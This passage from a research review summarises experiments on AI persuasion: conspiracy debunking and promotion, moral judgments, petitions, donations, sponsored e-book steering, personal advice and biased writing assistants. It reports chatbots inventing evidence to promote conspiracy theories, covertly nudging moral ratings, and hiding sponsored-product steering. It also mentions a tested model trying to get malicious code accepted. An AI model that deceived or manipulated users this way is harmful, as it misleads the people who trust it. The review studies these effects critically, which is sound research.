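| First | Participants learn that they are entering a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Chatbot has instructions to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Chatbot has instructions to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| First | Chatbot has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
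| Second | Original method | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Telling participants about the AI's aim made no detectable difference to the effect, though it should have weakened it if they had been deferring to a seemingly impartial machine. When the researchers pooled the second experiment with the two from 2024, the effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But even people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average) moved by nearly 11 points.

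To test whether people change their minds only when a conversation feels unthreatening, researchers presented the exchange as a debate. This also made no detectable difference, and neither did instructing the chatbot to inform rather than persuade. When told to inform, the chatbot still offered facts and counterarguments but made much less effort to build rapport, so warmth does not seem to be essential.

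The results for short replies are harder to reconcile with the political experiments. Shortening the replies halved the number of words and cut the factual claims per conversation from about 26 to 18. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the short replies should have done roughly 2.5 points worse. Instead, they did an estimated 2.7 points better, with an uncertainty interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 better. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted claims differently and studied different kinds of belief. Still, it suggests that answering the particular reason someone holds a belief matters more than the number of facts.

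The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to about 100%. That is close to the British result, where a 200-word message from GPT-4o was about 70% as persuasive as a conversation with it. Replying to objections probably helps, but most of the effect seems to come from the first tailored argument.

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The chatbot still said the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims. It made fewer than one specific empirical claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. As Costello and colleagues acknowledge, the ban removed facts, sources and precision together, so it's unclear from the experiment which of them matters most. The ban may also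 simply have made the chatbot bad at persuading people.

The researchers also checked whether the way they measured belief exaggerated the effect. Explaining a belief in detail can reveal gaps in it, and the summary sentence often included the participant's evidence, which someone could stop believing without giving up the theory. Belief dropped by 10.3 points when participants rated it before explaining it in detail, and by 13.3 points when the summary left out their evidence. Neither drop differed reliably from the one found with the original method.

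The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half the original effect. So it shows that the effect does not require neutrality, friendliness or length, but any of them could still add a few points.

Only a minority of believers were talked out of their theory. In the second experiment, average confidence fell from about 80 to 66, and 23% of those who started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. The rest still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false. Even so, the fall in confidence counts against the idea that believers ignore evidence altogether.

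### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

In these experiments, the chatbot always or usually argued for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot could also lead people into false beliefs. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. Starting with uncertain people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

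The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards and had allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it, and the two effects did not differ reliably in size. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference, as the model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points.

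One participant in the second experiment had heard that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and gave this a 49% chance of being true. GPT-4o backed the theory with fabricated evidence. During the conversation, the participant wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power, and afterwards was 99% confident that the theory was true.

In the first two experiments, participants rated the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, so its falsehoods did not seem to lower their opinion of it. This may be partly because participants had chosen theories they already found somewhat credible, so this chatbot was agreeing with them.

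After the final questions, the researchers told everyone who had talked with a conspiracy-promoting chatbot that it had probably made false claims, and a second chatbot went through the conversation and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief had reached 99% ended at 10%.

This shows that people can give up a newly acquired false belief under ideal conditions. The correction came within minutes, the researchers admitted the deception, and the second chatbot had the whole transcript. People misled by a chatbot in daily life usually get none of this. Because every participant got the correction, the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

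### The instruction to be accurate

The third experiment repeated the second, except that the chatbot no longer had permission to invent evidence and was told to always use accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against the conspiracy, about as much as before, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for the conspiracy, down from 11.9. The share of false claims in the pro-conspiracy conversations fell from 23% to 6%. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, and they treat its results as exploratory.

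The instruction made the chatbot less effective at promoting the conspiracy theory in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the chatbot failed to do so, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by about 14 points. In the rest, the chatbot did promote the theory, but it raised belief only 64% as much as it did without the instruction.

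A chatbot limited to the truth could therefore still mislead by picking out suggestive facts, leaving out context or placing true statements side by side so that they imply a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", and point out that a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will find nothing wrong with it. When Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, they found that falsehoods added nothing to political persuasion. The two findings are compatible because both sides of most policy debates can cite true facts, while a chatbot arguing for a false conspiracy theory will soon run short of them.

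The fourth experiment tested four leading models from early 2026 with their normal safeguards and explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in 62%, so belief fell by 14 points despite its instructions to raise it.

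About 41% of Claude's pro-conspiracy claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Claude also raised belief the most of the three, but the models differ in too many other ways to say why. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists instructions to argue for conspiracy theories, but ordinary safeguards did not guarantee this resistance in the other three.

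### Whether the truth has an advantage

When the chatbot was allowed to lie, arguing for the truth gave it no clear advantage in changing average belief. People can't check a dozen claims during a conversation, and the political experiments suggested that they are bad at noticing false ones, so an invented fact may persuade them as well as a real one.

But the averages don't show that large shifts were more common among participants who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. False arguments made many people slightly more inclined to believe the theory, while true ones led a smaller number to drop it almost entirely. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment.

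The truth had a larger advantage in what people said they would tell others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would publish a favourable post rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini had no reliable effect. The asymmetry appeared even among people whose own belief had not moved in the direction the chatbot argued.

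People may hold their public statements to a higher standard than their private beliefs because spreading nonsense can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs that chatbots create would spread less easily than corrections. However, participants only said what they would share and didn't publish anything. Costello and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't explain the result. Such a wish, they say, would have affected participants' answers about sharing as much as their answers about belief, but arguments for a conspiracy theory clearly raised only belief. That is not certain, because telling a researcher that you'd share a conspiracy theory may be more embarrassing than saying that you find it plausible.

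The participants in these experiments were all undecided, so the results don't show whether a chatbot could persuade someone who firmly rejects a theory, which may be much harder. Participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference. These results suggest that how much advantage the truth has over falsehood in a conversation with a chatbot depends mostly on how a company has trained the model and what instructions it has received.

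### Moral judgments

Moral judgments are harder to study in this way because researchers usually can't say which answer is correct. In an early experiment, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. Each of 767 Americans then read one of these answers and judged a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone causes the death of one. The advice swayed people's judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without the advice.

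That experiment used a single written answer and measured judgments only once, immediately afterwards. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested conversations and measured judgments again two weeks later. They recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, through the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. For each scenario, they rated how immoral the act was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again.

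In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and secretly tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the four control rounds, it chatted about a neutral topic such as cats and dogs.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8 among the 47 people who returned. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later, but this analysis covered only 26 people because many had not given any rating low enough to qualify. Ratings in the control rounds stayed near 5.4. The same people therefore moved in both directions, depending on what the chatbot argued.

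The design has a serious weakness, though. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives an 8 partly on a whim will probably give a lower number next time. The control rounds in the main analysis can't show this effect because they average high and low ratings together, so the falls and rises cancel out.

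Teng and colleagues addressed this in a supplementary analysis by splitting the control ratings into high and low groups. Neither group drifted reliably over the five minutes of a conversation, while the ratings the chatbot had targeted did change. The immediate effect therefore seems real, although the evidence for the lenient direction is weak (p = 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05).

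The two-week result is much weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, while the high control ratings also fell significantly, narrowing the gap the chatbot had opened. The researchers take this pattern as a sign that persuasion lasted. The low control ratings drifted upwards too, though not reliably. The supplementary analysis tested the two intervals separately. A better test would compare the change from the first rating to the last with the change in control scenarios that started at a similar level.

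Average ratings moved slightly further between the second rating and the follow-up, but the change was not statistically significant in either direction. The data therefore do not support the claim that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks.

The experiment also probably did not measure values. The researchers chose scenarios that people in a pilot study had judged moderately immoral, often without much confidence, so that participants' judgments could easily change. They instructed the chatbot to raise considerations such as motives, pressures and foreseeable harm. Someone who decides that the teacher with the ruler was under great strain may judge the act less harshly while caring just as much about children's welfare. To show a change in values, the researchers would have needed to find the same shift in scenarios the chatbot had never discussed, or in participants' views of abstract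 principles such as fairness.

The punishment ratings also suggest a narrow effect. Overall, they shifted slightly right after the conversations, but this effect had disappeared two weeks later. For scenarios where the chatbot had argued for strictness, participants wanted harsher punishment at the two-week follow-up but not immediately after the conversation. Its arguments for leniency had no reliable effect at either time. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate kind of judgment and that the chatbot's instructions did not mention it. This is a fair defence if they are claiming a narrow effect, but it fits poorly with a claim about "foundational moral values".

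Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. But people can like someone who is plainly trying to change their mind, so asking participants directly what the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test. Because participants spent the five-minute control rounds talking about cats, the experiment also can't show whether they would have revised their ratings after discussing the scenario with a chatbot that took no side.

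## Experiments on what people do after talking to a chatbot

People may rate a policy five points higher after talking to a chatbot without doing anything about it. Most chatbot experiments measure only the rating because it is easy to collect. A few recent experiments gave participants a chance to sign a petition, donate money or choose a product, or asked them weeks later whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

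### Petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two preregistered experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, including one against facial recognition and one against the treatment of breeding pigs. A chatbot instructed not to reveal its aim then tried to persuade the participant to sign. The control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Conversations averaged about seven minutes.

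Everyone then had the chance to sign the petition. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only completed signatures. Some people may still have signed to please the researchers, but signing required more of them than moving a slider.

The first experiment, in September 2025, used five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. The second, in March 2026, used four models and new persuasion strategies, and the increase was 19.7 points. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports this increase as a rise from about 21% to about 40%.

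The effects on money and effort were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organisation, and those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot gave 8p more on average. Participants could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The persuasive chatbot group made 2.3 more clicks, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. When they could move the money to a different charity, this group was 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was.

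The control group spent those minutes on something else, so all these figures include the effect of simply hearing about the cause. A leaflet might have produced part of that effect, but the researchers did not test one.

### Why the best arguments did not produce the most signatures

The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, with three kinds of instruction for each of the five models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much each version increased support for the petition and how much it increased signing. The two effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

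Participants also rated how much they had learned. Versions with higher ratings tended to raise support more (r = 0.87), which fits the earlier evidence that factual claims help to change attitudes. But the ratings did not predict which versions produced more signatures (r = −0.15).

With only 15 data points, these correlations are imprecise. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of about 0.65 to 0.96 for learning and attitude change, and −0.61 to 0.39 for learning and signing. The intervals do not overlap, so learning seems to be more closely related to attitude change than to signing. But a moderate positive link between learning and signing remains possible, as does one between support and signing, where the interval is about −0.47 to 0.55. Each version had only around 430 participants, and chance errors in the estimates tend to push a correlation towards zero. If all the versions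 were about equally good at getting signatures, the lack of variation would also make any correlation hard to detect.

The correlations also compare groups, not individuals. Among people who talked to the same version, those whose support rose most may still have been the most likely to sign. The results therefore show that ranking chatbots by their effect on attitudes may be a poor guide to their effect on behaviour, but not that a person's change of attitude is unrelated to what that person does.

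These analyses were exploratory in the first experiment, but the researchers preregistered them for the second and found much the same pattern across eight persuasion strategies. Eight points are even fewer than 15, so the direct comparison between strategies is better evidence, with roughly 1,000 people in each group. One strategy was to supply facts about the issue, the approach that had worked best in the British opinion experiments. It was again among the best at raising support for the petition, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. The other single strategies were:

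- appealing to emotion
- telling participants that they were the kind of person who acts on their values
- asking them to imagine regretting inaction
- explaining what one person's action could achieve

A chatbot that was free to combine all of these did best, at 23.7 points.

The researchers conclude that information drives attitudes but not behaviour. That seems too strong, since a chatbot that supplied facts about the issue still raised signing by 16 points. A narrower conclusion is that extra facts increase signing less than they increase support.

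The most likely explanation is that the conversations affected different people in different ways. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Someone who already objects to facial recognition may have little left to learn about it, but may never have signed a petition. Political scientists call getting such people to act "mobilization", as distinct from persuasion. The analysis was exploratory, although a check suggested that the pattern was not simply due to supporters having no room left on the rating scale.

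Beliefs and mock social media posts diverged in a similar way in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, but sharing a dubious theory is more likely to embarrass a person than signing a petition they already agree with.

### Donations to charity

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also reports an experiment with real donations. Participants talked by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, without being told which. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

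Claude increased the average donation by about 17p compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers increased it by about 6p. The canvassers' figure is uncertain, with an interval from 0p to nearly 13p, so the 11p gap is more secure than the claim that Claude was almost three times as effective. The canvassers normally raise money face to face, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

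Claude was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Someone who already likes the charity may find these more useful than evidence that a problem is serious. But participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on six other ways of encouraging donations, including helping them to plan and strengthening their commitment. The experiment tested no other instructions, so it can't show whether the facts made the difference.

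### Sponsored products

A chatbot can sway purchases more easily than political views, because people often have no firm preference between similar products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

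Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked with a chatbot based on one of five leading models, in one of four versions. In the first version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the other three, it was told to steer people towards those books. One of these three came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the chatbot was also told to hide the steering.

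| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| First in the chat, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Promoted by the chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 |
| Promoted, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
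| Promoted subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 |

Moving the sponsored books from a search page to a chat made no reliable difference, but having the chatbot promote them did. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, so the effect of promotion does not seem to depend on one company's product.

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people scored zero because only 22% of those who talked with the openly promoting chatbot, and 15% of those who talked with the subtle one, reported any bias. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

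The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a reduction of about 12 points, so they don't rule out an effect. The comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two versions. They tested the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in a separate experiment in February.

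The chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, but praise did not predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and unenthusiastic descriptions of them. The chatbots rarely made things up. The models chose these tactics themselves in response to each conversation, so the correlation doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. Still, it suggests that checking only a chatbot's claims about a sponsored product would miss much of the steering.

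After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked with a chatbot promoting sponsored books, so most of those who had first chosen to keep their book still did.

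Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created "genuine conviction". That is doubtful. Around two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, which suggests that many did not much want any of the books. The chatbot also chose its sponsored titles from the closest matches to each request, so it often steered people from one suitable book to another. People may have kept the book only because it was a good enough substitute. The same steering could do far more harm with loans or insurance policies, where one option can be much worse than another.

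### Following personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested how often people act on chatbots' advice about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked with it about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

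By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said the same, because the chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies. The 16-point difference is a better measure of what the personal conversations added than the headline figure of 75.6%. But it does not show how many people did something they would not have done otherwise, since someone who already meant to see a doctor could truthfully report following advice to see one.

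The figures are also self-reported. Participants may have misremembered, or said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to, and "following" advice can mean anything from one attempt to a lasting change. Random assignment does not remove these problems if people feel more pressure to report progress on a serious problem than on a hobby.

Participants did not seem more cautious when more was at stake. They reported following advice more than 60% of the time even when a language model had classed it as high-stakes. Giving GPT-4o background information about the person raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. *Tailored to you* by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), a later five-day experiment on relationship advice, suggests that repeated use deserves more attention than personalisation, because it accounted for more of the change in how useful, competent and close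 the chatbot seemed.

Following the advice did not measurably improve people's well-being more than talking about a hobby did. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other matters into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed advice improved more, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies, perhaps because these people were already more motivated to change their lives. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

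The trial found no sign of widespread harm either, but an automatic filter had replaced any reply it judged harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The result therefore provides little evidence about unfiltered chatbots, or about people in a crisis who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

### Small actions and paid attention

Apart from some of the personal advice, these experiments concerned small actions involving a signature, part of a £1 bonus or an e-book. Researchers do not yet know whether a chatbot could as easily change how someone votes or whether they get vaccinated. Some other experiments have measured only intentions, such as willingness to repair a quarrel, which are even weaker evidence of what people will do. The actions that concern security researchers are also more consequential. AISI's *What have we learnt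 about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in which a model under test tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. Findings about petitions are of little use for estimating how often such an attempt would succeed.

As in the opinion experiments, the researchers paid people for their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* argues that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, since a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a persuasive conversation. This applies less to shopping, where people come to the chatbot for a recommendation and would hear the sales pitch anyway. For petitions, one piece of evidence comes from outside a paid study, though it concerns help with writing rather than conversation. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs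 but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found that when the petition site Change.org introduced an AI writing tool, the texts of petitions changed but their success did not.

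## Experiments on biased writing suggestions and biased answers

A writing assistant suggests words or sentences as a person types. If its suggestions keep favouring one side of an issue, the writer may come to favour that side too, even though they asked only for help with their text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this, with 1,506 Americans, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*.

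Participants replied to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. About a second and a half after they stopped typing, the assistant suggested a continuation, which they could accept word by word or ignore.

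People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also affected people's answers to a survey afterwards, which suggests that people weren't just letting a machine finish a paid task for them. In the survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD, close to the 0.22 SD that Albarracin and Shavitt give as typical for a persuasive message.

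Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds wrote the most slanted posts, but the slant was still clear among those who took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

A weakness of the experiment is that the researchers did not measure opinions beforehand. They asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task, and the assistant had shifted even those answers by 0.14 standard deviations.

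### A larger test on more issues

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) explains that in the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. Some had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than the control group's did.

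Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before they wrote. The list had a weaker effect than the live suggestions, so new arguments alone probably can't explain the whole shift.

The second experiment, with 1,097 participants, asked for people's opinions weeks before they wrote, which the 2023 study had not done. The essays were about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. Participants who had the assistant shifted their opinions towards the position its suggestions supported, while the control group's opinions did not shift.

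### Why warnings failed

Few participants noticed the bias. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of participants whose opinion the assistant supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants in the newer experiments called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". One suggestion was that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. On its own, this is an ordinary argument, and the bias shows only when every suggestion supports the same side.

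In the second of the newer experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reliably reduced the shift. However, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that in persuasive chats, messages about a chatbot's bias cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 23% to 28%.

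One possible reason is that writers can't tell from a general warning which arguments to discount. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments addressed specific false claims, but learning that an assistant is biased against the death penalty doesn't make its constitutional argument any weaker. Williams-Ceci says warnings might work better if they appeared alongside the suggestions, but the experiments did not test this.

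### How suggestions change what people write

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write with such a tool. They interviewed 19 people who had just used a biased assistant for the social media task, replaying each person's session on screen to help them recall their thoughts. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

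Writers normally start by searching their memory for something to say. With the assistant, a suggestion often appeared before they had finished, and they started to judge it instead. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." If they broadly agreed with the suggestion, they tended to accept it and then reworded it or added an example from their own life. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing".

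The participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit any suggestion. But they could only judge the ideas the assistant offered. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment because, they said, the negative suggestions "weren't wrong". Some people who disagreed with a suggestion still changed topic, writing rebuttals to points they would not otherwise have raised.

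The session records support this account. Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from its suggestions but finished only about 7.5% sooner, so they seem to have spent much of the saved time reading them. The odds that a topic appeared in someone's post were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested it at least once. In the text people had written themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

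These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever the person had typed, so someone already writing about bullying would get more suggestions about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and shows that the assistants did change what people wrote about. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, while people with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected with others.

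### Why opinions change as well

Reactive writing explains how an assistant's ideas get into a text, but not why the writer then believes them. Bhat and colleagues point to self-persuasion, the finding that people are more easily convinced by arguments they have produced or developed themselves. Their study did not test whether writers whose topics changed most also changed their opinions most.

In Dolan's article, Williams-Ceci gives three more specific possible explanations and says the experiments could not distinguish between them. People may infer their opinion from what they have just written. They may notice that their essay doesn't match their opinion and adjust the opinion. Or they may find the arguments for one side easier to remember when they take the survey.

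The third possibility seems the most likely if the suggestions also affected people who didn't use them. Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggested text, though they may still have picked up the assistant's topics. This evidence is uncertain, because Williams-Ceci's own remark that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants might only mean that the average included them.

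New information could also explain more of the effect than the comparison with the list suggests. People can skim a list, but a sentence that appears at the cursor is hard to ignore, so the live suggestions may have worked better just because people read them more carefully. To rule this out, researchers would need a group that read each argument equally closely without writing about it.

The explanations also differ on how long the change in opinion should last. If it depends on which arguments come easily to mind, it may fade within hours, but people who have concluded that they hold an opinion may keep it. Both teams measured opinions only shortly after the writing task.

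### Biases that pass from people to AI and back

AI systems can learn a bias from human judgments, without anyone instructing them to be biased, and then pass it on to other people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed this with a simple task. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

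The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. A classifier exaggerates a small bias when its training data are noisy. If it can't find a pattern in the images that predicts people's answers, it is right most often when it gives the more common answer. When the researchers trained it on almost entirely correct answers with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced that bias, but when they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every group as sad.

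Another 50 people did the task alone and then with this classifier. With the classifier, they answered first, saw the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when they worked alone, but 61% of their first answers in the last block with the AI were "more sad". They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's, so they must have learned the bias from earlier rounds. When human participants took the place of the classifier, the bias did not grow.

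People's beliefs about the source also affected their answers. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as another person's, the share of "more sad" answers rose to only 55%. The share was about the same when they presented human answers as an AI's.

None of these systems was generative. In a second task, in which people estimated the movement of dots, the "AI" was a set of fixed formulas. A biased formula made people's estimates more biased, and they underestimated how much it had affected them. An accurate formula reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

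Only the last of the main experiments used a generative system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When prompted for photographs of a financial manager, it produced images of white men 85% of the time. The experiment had 100 participants, who chose the probable financial manager from a set of six faces. Among those who saw the Stable Diffusion images, the share of choices that were white men rose from 32% to 38%. The share did not rise among those who saw abstract patterns instead.

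Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they did not train a new AI on the answers of people whom the first AI had influenced. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that this step happens when biased decisions end up in the data used to train later models. It cites hiring experiments in which people copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly.

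Evidence from forecasting does not show such a loop. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models and human forecasters across categories of question. Before ChatGPT, the two error patterns were very similar (a correlation of 0.87). If forecasters had then started to absorb the models' errors, the correlation should have stayed the same or risen, but it fell to −0.28. The mix of questions may have changed, so this is weak evidence against a loop.

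### Stereotypes in AI-written descriptions

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI output can strengthen gender stereotypes. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose words to describe each person's character. At first, they tended to choose words associated with that person's gender. They then judged new faces with what they believed was advice from an AI.

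In the first two experiments, the researchers chose the recommended words. In the other two, GPT-3.5 wrote short descriptions of each person from words the researchers supplied. Stereotyped descriptions strengthened the participants' original bias, and descriptions that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it. Neutral descriptions removed the bias in one experiment but not in the other.

When the advice was only a pair of words, stereotyped advice had more influence than advice that went against stereotypes. In the second experiment, participants' choices reflected 46% of the bias in stereotyped recommendations but only 29% of the bias in the others. With GPT-3.5's descriptions, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

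The advice stayed on the screen while participants chose, and the only other information they had was a face. The experiments therefore show that people follow such advice, but not that their stereotypes changed. To find that out, the researchers would have had to test them again without the advice.

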